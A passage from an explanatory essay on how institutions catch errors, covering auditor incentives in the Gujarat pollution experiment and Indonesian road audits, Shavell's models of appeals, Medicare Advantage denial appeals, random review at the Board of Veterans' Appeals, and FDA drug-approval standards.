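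The board itself has been weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, although the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced four of the board's five members. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, and Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026) reported an approved budget of $350 million for 2027. Enforcement had already slowed in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases against auditors that year before the previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. In November 2026 the board announced five specialised enforcement units, so it still intends to punish auditors.

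Demetrios Logothetis, who became chair of the PCAOB in February 2026, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the firms he now oversees. According to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to confirm that the system works. A bad system can cause errors in hundreds of audits, so this could prevent more errors than correcting files one at a time. But it also moves inspectors further from the original evidence, and comes close to the practice of checking other people's checks that the accounting scholar Michael Power criticised. The public would probably see less too, because the board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm doesn't address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

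### The Gujarat experiment

After the Enron reforms, companies still paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when that changes, using pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required factories there with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for filing false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

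In practice, few people believed the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the results useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules with four parts:

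1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

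The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had kept the old system, where the auditors did not expect a backcheck. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the backcheck readings met the legal limit, but the auditors had reported about 85% as meeting it. The difference of 29 percentage points is the study's measure of false compliance.

Honest error is unlikely to explain the auditors' readings. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. And 59% of the backchecks were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions. The auditors seem to have written down figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention.

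Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, while backchecks found 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. That these firms reported much more honestly when their incentives changed also counts against a view, discussed by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client.

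About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings, which came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, but they had reasons to think those readings were real.

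The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of violations where the reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was under one and a half times the limit. More truthful audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. If it had ignored the reports, the plants would have had little reason to clean up.

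The experiment tested the four parts only together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Pay for accuracy may have had an effect, since reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, but this compares one year with the next, and something else may also have changed. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent backcheck at one of their clients, which suggests that the backchecks had an effect of their own.

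The parts probably work better together, so a government that copied only the cheapest one could not expect the same result. An auditor on a flat fee could still accept a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. With backchecks alone, the plant could still choose the most lenient auditor it could find. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, their fee would not have covered the laboratory work. Together, the parts make lying riskier and remove much of the reward for it, as the deterrence condition requires.

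Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant and a benefit of $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Financial audits are also harder to repeat than pollution audits. A technician can measure the same chimney again in a day, but a second opinion on the value of a bank's loans may take weeks and still leave room for honest disagreement.

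### Certain audits and village meetings in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared professional auditors with a cheaper alternative, checking by the people who lose from corruption. He studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Normally, a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government. Before construction began, Olken told a random group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects and that the results would be read out at a public meeting. In other villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for the spending, and in some he added anonymous comment forms.

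Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and surveys established local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with the amount each village had reported. The difference was missing spending, most of which was probably stolen.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of the total. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on overall losses. Villagers reduced the theft of wages, which many would have noticed in their own pay, but not the theft of materials. A road with too little gravel harms each villager only slightly, so each can leave the complaining to someone else. The comment forms worked better when schools handed them out than when village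 officials did, perhaps because officials could keep them away from critics.

Even when an audit was guaranteed, much of the money still went missing. Olken suggests that auditors mostly found faults in procedures and paperwork, which rarely led to punishment, so village officials who expected an audit could still expect to keep the money. The audits also led project officials to give more of the paid work to their relatives, which was harder to prosecute than theft. Olken compared a 4% chance of an audit with certainty, so we cannot tell from his results whether auditing one village in five would have worked nearly as well. His results do show that inviting the public to check for fraud is a poor substitute for a professional audit when the fraud is hard to see.

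### Changing the auditor

Mandatory rotation is meant to weaken the tie between auditor and client without changing who pays. An auditor who must leave in a few years has less future income to protect. She also knows that a successor will soon go through the same books and may find what she overlooked. But rotation also loses expertise, and a new auditor depends more on what managers tell her until she has learned the business.

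During the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, three former SEC chairmen spoke in favour of making companies change audit firms. Congress required only a change of partner. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies and banks to change firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer if the company puts the work out to tender.

The evidence partly supports the worry about expertise. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy, in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), found that fraudulent accounts in the United States were more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client, with no increase after long relationships. This does not prove that inexperience was to blame, since dishonest companies may change auditors more often. The directors who hire auditors also value experience. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair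 Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the more than 250 audit committee chairs the PCAOB interviewed during 2025 saw continuity in the audit team as important for quality. These chairs know the work well, but they are also the auditors' customers and may mistake a comfortable relationship for a good one.

Rotation is also weak protection if the company chooses the replacement. In Gujarat, no auditor could stay at a plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still reported false readings because a reputation for leniency helped them win their next client. Italy's rotation law forced Parmalat to replace its main auditor in 1999, but the outgoing firm kept auditing the Cayman Islands subsidiary that later claimed to hold the missing €4 billion.

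Duflo and colleagues suggest that an outside body could assign auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. South Korea has tried something similar. Under a 2018 law, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the financial regulator picks one for the next three. The companies still pay, and many have complained about higher fees. The three-year term is also short, and if Carcello and Nagy's pattern reflects inexperience, the assigned auditor leaves at about the time she knows the company well enough to be most useful.

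## Appeals and random review of decisions

When an office makes an error in one person's case, that person may already know where it is, while an auditor has to look for it in records that may hide it. A woman who loses a disability claim because the office mixed up two medical files will probably notice the mistake. The villagers in Olken's study similarly noticed money missing from their own wages but not gravel missing from the road. Appeals use this knowledge by letting the person who lost decide whether another body reviews the case.

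### What the losing party knows

The economist Steven Shavell (1995) argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that correcting mistakes through appeals may cost less than raising the quality of every trial, because the appeal tribunal sits only when somebody brings it a case. On this argument, the disappointed party starts the appeal because a higher court that had to find the bad decisions itself would have to read the good ones too.

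The benefit office in our example gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and its checker catches 80% of errors but overturns 5% of correct decisions. Reviewing every file left 65 decisions wrong. If everyone who received a wrong decision appeals and nobody else does, the checker reads 100 files instead of 1,000 and corrects 80 of them. The checker sees no correct decisions and so can't overturn any, which leaves 20 decisions wrong.

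This works only if people with good cases appeal and people with bad cases don't. The cost of appealing can separate the two groups. Suppose $1,000 is at stake, and the tribunal finds for 80% of the claimants whom the office wrongly refused and 5% of those it rightly refused. An appeal is then worth $800 on average to someone with a good case and $50 to someone with a bad one. If appealing costs $200, only people with good cases will appeal. At $20 everybody appeals and the tribunal has to read every refusal, while at $900 nobody appeals.

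People must also be able to tell whether they have a good case. A driver who gets a parking ticket knows whether he was in town that day, but a patient may not know whether her insurer applied the right clinical rule. Her doctor may know but not have time to argue about it. A $200 cost is also a bigger obstacle for a pensioner than for a company, so it deters some people because their cases are weak and others because they have little money.

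### How the threat of appeal restrains a biased judge

In 1995 Shavell studied errors that a court had already made. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) examines how the prospect of an appeal changes the original decision. In this model, the judge knows the right answer but prefers a different one, for example because of a bribe or a private opinion about what is fair.

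Suppose the right award is 100 and the judge would like to make the defendant pay 150. Either side can appeal at a cost of 10, and the appeal court always sets the award at 100. If the judge awards 150, the defendant appeals, because she can spend 10 to save 50. She would appeal any award above 110. At 110 the saving only equals the cost, and Shavell assumes that she then doesn't appeal. The claimant would likewise appeal any award below 90. Any award from 90 to 110 will therefore stand, and the appeal court will change any other to 100. The judge prefers 110 to 100, so the judge awards 110 and nobody appeals.

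The threat of appeal has improved the award by 40 without the appeal court hearing a case. No one has to punish the judge, because the prospect of ending up with 100 is enough to change the award. But the threat has no effect inside the range, so a judge who would like to award 105 does so, and the defendant pays 5 too much.

In theory the court could remove even that error. If it could commit to awarding 90 in every appeal from this judge, the defendant would appeal any award above 100, so the judge would award exactly 100. Shavell points out that real appeal courts have to follow legal principles and can hardly promise to make a wrong award.

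In the model, the error that remains is as large as the cost of appealing, up to the judge's full bias, which is a strong reason to keep appeals cheap. Suppose the correct award is 100. If an appeal costs 40, the judge awards 140, and if it costs 50 or more, the judge can award the full 150. If an appeal costs 10 and a legal aid fund offers to pay 8 of it, the award falls from 110 to 102. If the fund offers to pay everything, the award is correct. The fund never has to spend the money, because nobody appeals. The costs of several levels of appeal add up. With two levels at 10 each, the first judge may award as much as 120 if the judges at the middle level share the bias.

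A low number of appeals is therefore hard to interpret. A judge faces no appeals whether awarding 110 because appeals are cheap or 150 because no defendant can afford one.

Shavell explains that real courts hear appeals because judges cannot be sure who will bring one. Suppose half of all defendants can appeal for 10, the other half would have to pay 40, and the judge cannot tell them apart. No one would appeal an award of 110. An award of 140 would stand half the time and be reduced to 100 on appeal the other half, for an average of 120, so the biased judge chooses 140. A personal penalty for reversal, which made no difference before, now matters. If each reversal hurts the judge more than a 20-point cut in the award would, the judge goes back to 110. Since people now spend money on appeals, Shavell concludes that an appeals system can cost more than it is worth, and that subsidies may not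 be worthwhile either.

The threat of appeal deters a biased judge most when appealing is free, but some cost helps keep out hopeless cases. A deposit that winners get back partly solves this, though it still shuts out people who cannot find the money. In the $1,000 example, someone with a good case loses $20 of a $100 deposit on average, while someone with a bad case loses $95 on average for an expected gain of $50.

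### Why random monitoring costs more

Random monitoring can restrain the same judge. Suppose an inspector reads some decisions at random. If a decision is wrong, the inspector corrects it and imposes a penalty that hurts the judge as much as taking 450 points off the award would. Awarding 150 gains the judge 50 if the inspector doesn't read the decision. If the inspector reads one decision in ten, the expected gain (0.9 × 50) and the expected penalty (0.1 × 450) are both 45, so the judge stops awarding 150 once the inspector reads more than one in ten. If the penalty were half as large, the inspector would have to read about 18% of decisions.

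Someone has to pay for those inspections every year, even after every judge complies, because the inspector has to read the decisions to find the bad ones. An appeal court can leave the good ones alone. Shavell calls appeals monitoring from below by an informed party, and inspections monitoring from above by an uninformed one. But he does not claim that appeals are always better, because the judge who fears only an appeal awards 110, while the inspected judge awards exactly 100.

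Monitoring does not work without a penalty. If an inspector reads one decision in ten and only corrects it, the judge can still award 150 every time, and the award will stand in nine cases out of ten. An inspector who can only recommend corrections changes nothing, because the judge can ignore them.

Monitoring has a further advantage where only one side can appeal. People can appeal when the US Social Security Administration refuses them a benefit, but nobody appeals on the taxpayer's behalf when it pays someone who does not qualify. Suppose again that the right payment is 100 and an appeal costs 10. An official who would like to pay 50 has to pay 90 to avoid an appeal, but one who would like to pay 150 can do so. Appeals therefore correct only the errors that hurt the side that can bring them. If half of the benefit office's 100 errors were payments to people who should have received nothing,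 appeals would find none of those 50, while an inspector drawing files at random would be as likely to find them as the other 50.

Sometimes the imbalance is deliberate. In criminal cases, ordinarily only the accused can appeal, which fits the view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. In a benefit office, the imbalance may exist only because nobody thought about claims that were wrongly approved.

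### Appeals against American health insurers

More than half of the people in Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, now get their cover from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer can profit by refusing care. The insurer requires prior authorisation for most expensive treatments, which means that the doctor must ask for approval before treating the patient. If the insurer refuses, the patient can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its decision, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

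The health policy research organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

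That makes roughly 470,000 appeals, of which 380,000 succeeded. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials, and the 80.7% success rate can't be assumed to hold for them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as Shavell's argument requires, so the denials that are appealed should be worse decisions than the rest. But illness, poor advice and exhaustion also keep people from appealing, so the unappealed denials may include many bad ones. Successful appeals amount to 9% of all denials. From the appeal figures alone, the share of denials that insurers got wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 98%, if none was.

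Successful appeals can still set a minimum for the number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show this for social media posts that a platform removes automatically. Estimating the error rate from appeals would require the people who appeal to resemble those who don't, but a minimum doesn't require this, because every justified reversal is one error. In an invented example, a platform that aims to be wrong in at most 3% of removals takes down a million posts and later restores 47,000 of them on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those restorations were unjustified. The paper is purely theoretical, and all three authors work for Meta, which runs such platforms.

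The minimum holds only if the second reviewer judged the same evidence by the same standard. That is doubtful in Medicare Advantage. KFF notes that a successful appeal may mean that the original request lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In that case, the insurer's first decision was correct given the documents it had, though the patient still had to wait for treatment. So even 9% may be too high a minimum for insurers' mistakes.

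### What a random sample of denials found

To learn about denials that nobody appealed, reviewers have to draw some at random. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this once, for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It sampled 250 of the authorisation requests that 15 large insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019, and a similar number of refused payments. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and physicians read the medical records when the question was whether the patient needed the treatment. A physician who thought the patient did need it took the case to a panel of three.

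The reviewing physicians concluded that 13% of the denied authorisation requests had met Medicare's rules. In one case an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such rule, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In other cases the insurer asked for records already in the file.

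In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. Using that figure as the error rate for all denials would have overstated the rate by a factor of six. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so successful appeals came to about 6% of all denials. Even if every successful appeal corrected a denial that broke Medicare's rules, the random sample suggests that roughly half of such denials would have stood. This comparison is rough because the sample covered one week at 15 insurers, while the appeals data covered a whole year at all insurers.

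The 13% figure has its own weaknesses. Medicare's guidance was too vague for HHS OIG to determine whether insurers were allowed to apply some of the extra criteria behind these denials, so a few may have been legitimate. The reviewers also had to rely on the records that insurers sent. HHS OIG sampled only denials, so it could not find requests that insurers wrongly approved. That omission matters less for insurers than for a benefit office, because insurers lose money on wrongful approvals and so have a strong reason to look for them.

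In June 2026 the inspector general published two reports on care after a hospital stay, using data from 19 insurers for June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover from an operation or illness. The other, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets out the appeal rates for all three. Multiplying the share of denials that people appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded gives the last column:

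| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The reversal rate on appeal for nursing facilities is more than twice that for the two kinds of hospital care, but the share of all denials overturned is only slightly higher. Patients appealed far more of the hospital denials, and some of the difference in reversal rates may arise because those appeals included more weak cases. However, a low appeal rate does not always accompany a high reversal rate. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, people appealed only 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those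 appeals.

### Why insurers deny requests and then give way

A 95% reversal rate is closer to the version of Shavell's model with uncertain appeals than to his basic model, in which the first decision-maker avoids appeals by deciding well enough. An insurer that refuses a nursing stay knows that the patient probably won't appeal, and if she does, the insurer can approve the stay and pay what it would have paid anyway. An insurer that refuses 100 stays can expect to pay for about 17 after appeals. At $16,000 per stay, Medicare's own average payment in 2023, it avoids paying $1.3 million for the other 83, less the cost of whatever other care those patients need.

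If the independent reviewer overrules the insurer at a later stage, the plan's public star rating suffers. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to reverse a denial themselves than risk this. An insurer that issues a bad denial can avoid the lower rating by backing down when challenged. But the first refusal still delayed patients' care, by five to six days on average for the three services in the table.

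None of this proves that insurers deny valid requests on purpose. HHS OIG also says that the outside contractors who process many of the requests may lack training and supervision. One contractor, naviHealth, is owned by the country's largest Medicare Advantage insurer and handled half of all requests for nursing facilities. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. Poor work by contractors and deliberate denials by insurers would produce similar figures. In either case, the inspector general is concerned about the patients who did not appeal.

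Figures for 2025 give some support to the idea that outside review makes insurers more willing to overturn their own denials. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike the other two markets, Medicare Advantage automatically sends denials that an insurer upholds to an independent reviewer. But the markets' members and rules also differ in many other ways.

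The 67% does not show that the Medicare Advantage rate has fallen from 80.7%, because the two figures cover different insurers and requests. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and includes urgent requests. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, which have 69% of the members. KFF also weighted each insurer in the 2025 figure by its membership instead of its number of appeals. This gives more weight to Kaiser Permanente, whose members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024. Its reversal rate was the lowest of the six in 2025, at 40%, so the weighting lowers the average.

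### Random review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The inspector general used random review to measure errors, and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals tried to use it to correct them as well. The Board is part of the Department of Veterans Affairs and had about 90 judges in the late 2010s. They hear appeals from veterans after the department denies them a benefit, usually a disability benefit. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the independent Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court often finds fault with the Board's decision and sends the case back for the Board to decide again (a remand). Each remand can add years to a case.

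In 1998 the Board set up a quality review office to reduce remands. A computer picked draft decisions at random, and an elite group of staff attorneys checked them. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) treats this process as a natural experiment. For nearly 15 years, 5–10% of drafts went to review, and because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office.

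They compared the two groups' later outcomes using internal records of nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed decisions as often as unreviewed ones, and the court reversed or remanded them just as often. The estimates were precise, so the study was large enough to have detected an appreciable benefit.

The experiment could not detect deterrence, which is partly how random checks are supposed to work. If the chance of a review had made the judges more careful with every draft, both groups would have improved equally, and a comparison between them would show no difference. But the Board's judges had little to fear from a review. In *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) told Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that judges could handle a reviewer's memo however they chose, including by ignoring it. The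 Board did not track what they did.

Although the reviews failed to prevent remands, the Board published the share of sampled drafts in which its reviewers found no error and called it an accuracy rate. The rate for 2018 was 94%, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, Ho and David Marcus, on the website of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. That year the Board decided 62% more cases than in 2017.

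Ho and Marcus contrast the Board's 94% with what happened in court. When the reviewers had found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court still reversed or remanded it about three-quarters of the time. But that rate, like the insurers' 80.7%, covers only the decisions people chose to appeal. Suppose 60 of 1,000 decisions contain errors, and veterans appeal 50, most of them from those 60. The court could remand 40 of the 50 and the Board's 94% would still be right.

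Another of their findings avoids this problem because it compares the reviewers and the court on the same decisions. The reviewers found the judge's reasoning inadequate one-sixth as often as the court did. The court may have been too strict, and a remand does not mean that the veteran should have won. But the office was meant to catch the decisions that the court would send back, and it missed most of them.

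### Why the review failed

The reviewers applied a much more lenient test than the court. Out of respect for the judges' independence, they recorded only errors that the Board called "undebatable", and by the time of Curda's testimony a majority of the reviewers and their chief had to agree before they could send a memo. The court, however, mostly remands cases because the Board has not explained its reasons well enough, which accounted for about three-quarters of the reasons for remand that Curda's team examined. Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable. One of the Board's responses to earlier GAO recommendations had also narrowed the count. GAO noted in 2005 that the Board had stopped counting errors that could not lead to a reversal or remand.

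The Board also had a reason to prefer the lenient test, because it presented the accuracy rate to Congress as evidence of good work. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, such measures affected the Board's funding. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the failure was "likely by design", since reporting high accuracy conflicted with finding mistakes. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and argue that the Board used the programme to mollify Congress.

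Judges also had little time to do better. SIEPR describes a weekly load of 25 to 30 cases, many with thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." Memos about their drafts could not give judges more time for later cases.

The reviewers' employer gained from a particular finding, much as the Gujarat factories did when they paid their own auditors. The reviewers themselves were honest lawyers, as far as anyone has shown, and nobody bribed them. Choosing cases at random makes the sample fair, but reviewers still have to read the cases critically. Someone also has to compare their findings with an outside standard from time to time. The Board had such a standard in the court's decisions, which its lawyers read and used in training but did not use to test the accuracy rate.

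Such a programme may have had the wrong aim from the start. ACUS (2021), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says that quality assurance, unlike appeals, is not mainly meant to correct individual cases. By reviewing one draft in twenty, the Board could not have directly corrected more than a twentieth of its errors. The reviews would have been more useful for finding out which errors were common and why. In November 2023, though, Curda reported that the Board had not fully analysed the causes of its most common errors or of the court's remands.

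### What the Board has changed

GAO's investigators, whose findings Curda presented, could not confirm the Board's published accuracy rates. Based on 1,779 drafts, the Board reported that 91.9% of decisions under its newer appeals procedure in the 2022 financial year were free of error. One official calculated the rate, and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined. Over those four years, the court fully or partly remanded more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it. The Board's officials blamed this on the vague legal requirement to give adequate reasons, and pointed out that lawyers for the two sides agree to many remands before a judge examines the case.

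The online edition of GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) tracks the progress of GAO's four recommendations up to July 2025. The Board has carried out two. Since December 2024 it has had written rules for the calculation, a second official must certify each calculation, and the result is now called a "quality assurance rate". Judges must also reply to each memo within ten days and say whether they will correct the error. The Board says that most judges agree to correct it.

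The Board has hired a consultant to help with the third recommendation, a plan for finding the causes of common errors and remands. It rejects the fourth, a study of how consistently its judges decide, arguing that judges should be free from pressure and that cases differ. GAO replies that a study would not force anyone to decide differently and could show where judges need training. The Board's concern is reasonable when a review leads to a penalty, because a judge who fears the reviewers may start deciding cases to please them. It is a weaker argument against measuring whether two judges would decide the same veteran's case the same way.

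A judge's promise to correct a draft is also not evidence that the court will uphold the decision. The Board could check by repeating Ho and colleagues' comparison. It already has most of the data it would need, because it still picks drafts at random and receives the court's rulings.

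## Regulators: licences, inspections and penalties

A regulator can stop an activity, whereas the reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals could only send memos and an auditor can only refuse to sign. It can forbid the sale of a medicine until the maker has shown that it is safe, inspect a kitchen unannounced, and fine or close a business that breaks the rules. It can therefore prevent harms that no appeal could put right, such as a plane crash. But its mistakes also do more harm, and the companies it oversees have more to gain from winning it over.

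### Drugs and the reversed burden of proof

Companies can sell most new products without prior approval, and a critic who wants one withdrawn has to show that it does harm. Drug approval reverses this burden of proof. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until it has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug works and the FDA has approved it.

The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which must come from adequate and well-controlled studies. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, explains that such studies must separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. Researchers usually do this by assigning patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment and hiding who received which.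 The FDA must also find that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so it can reject a drug that works.

*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an archived guide to the process, describes how the agency's staff reanalyse the data rather than rely on the company's analysis. For example, a medical reviewer may disagree with the company about which patients should count and ask the agency's statisticians to redo the calculation. According to an older National Academies report, reviewers often spent half or more of their time on an application assessing whether the data were valid.

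Readers of medical journals get much less protection. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, quotes researchers who describe a pattern in which trials met their main goal, but the FDA then analysed the primary data and found critical risks or flawed methods. The published results for one cancer treatment had not made clear a concern about deaths linked to treatment delays and adverse reactions.

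### Approving a bad drug and delaying a good one

In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety data insufficient. The drug was already on sale in Europe, where thousands of children were born with severe limb defects after their mothers took it during pregnancy. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective as well as safe.

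A regulator can also err by keeping a good drug from patients. If a drug would save 2,000 lives a year, an unnecessary year of review means 2,000 more deaths. Nobody can identify these victims, because their death certificates list the disease as the cause, and most of their families never learn that a treatment was under review. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and they have doctors and lawyers to take up their cases. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to ask for another study.

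Patients can draw attention to a regulator's delays if they know what they are missing. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created a quicker approval route for drugs that treat serious diseases. It lets companies rely on indirect signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. But some of the resulting approvals have been doubtful. HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 of these drugs and raised concerns about three.

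Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the FDA is too cautious overall. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), an advocacy group's case against the agency, reports that the number of drugs in trials has risen from about 11,000 to more than 14,000 while annual approvals have held steady. But the figures would look the same if companies were testing more drugs that do not work, and the group itself warns that the data give only a high-level view.

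The number of trials the FDA requires shows the trade-off more exactly. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, note that requiring two successful trials cuts this from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, because the drug must be lucky twice. But a good drug can be unlucky. If each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, both will succeed only 81% of the time. For 10,000 candidate drugs, the results depend on how many of them work:

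| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 4,500 | 125 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 4,050 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 450 | 238 |
| 500 | 2 | 405 | 6 |

If half the candidate drugs work, the second trial keeps out 122 useless drugs but also 450 good ones. If only one in twenty works, it keeps out 232 useless drugs and 45 good ones, and without it about a third of the approved drugs would be useless. In practice a company can repeat a trial that narrowly failed, so some of the good drugs would be delayed rather than rejected. The calculation also assumes that the two trials are independent. If both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, both can mislead doctors in the same way, and Prasad and Makary rightly object that counting trials doesn't protect against bad design.

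Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, one of his top deputies, announced that one trial plus supporting evidence would be the new default. They argued that companies now understand their drugs' biology too well to test many useless ones. But The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026) reported that roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had already won approval on a single study. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the agency's drug centre, expected the announcement to matter mainly for common diseases.

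Both men have since left, and lawyers disagree about what the FDA's policy now is. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads the June draft as making one trial the default, which could shift part of the burden of proof back to the agency by making it justify asking for a second. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) finds no explicit default in the same document. The draft warns that one trial at the usual threshold may not be enough for a drug that looked unlikely to work beforehand, as in the lower half of the table. The agency also lacks a permanent head. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect this to last for the rest of President Trump's term.

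### The pyramid of responses

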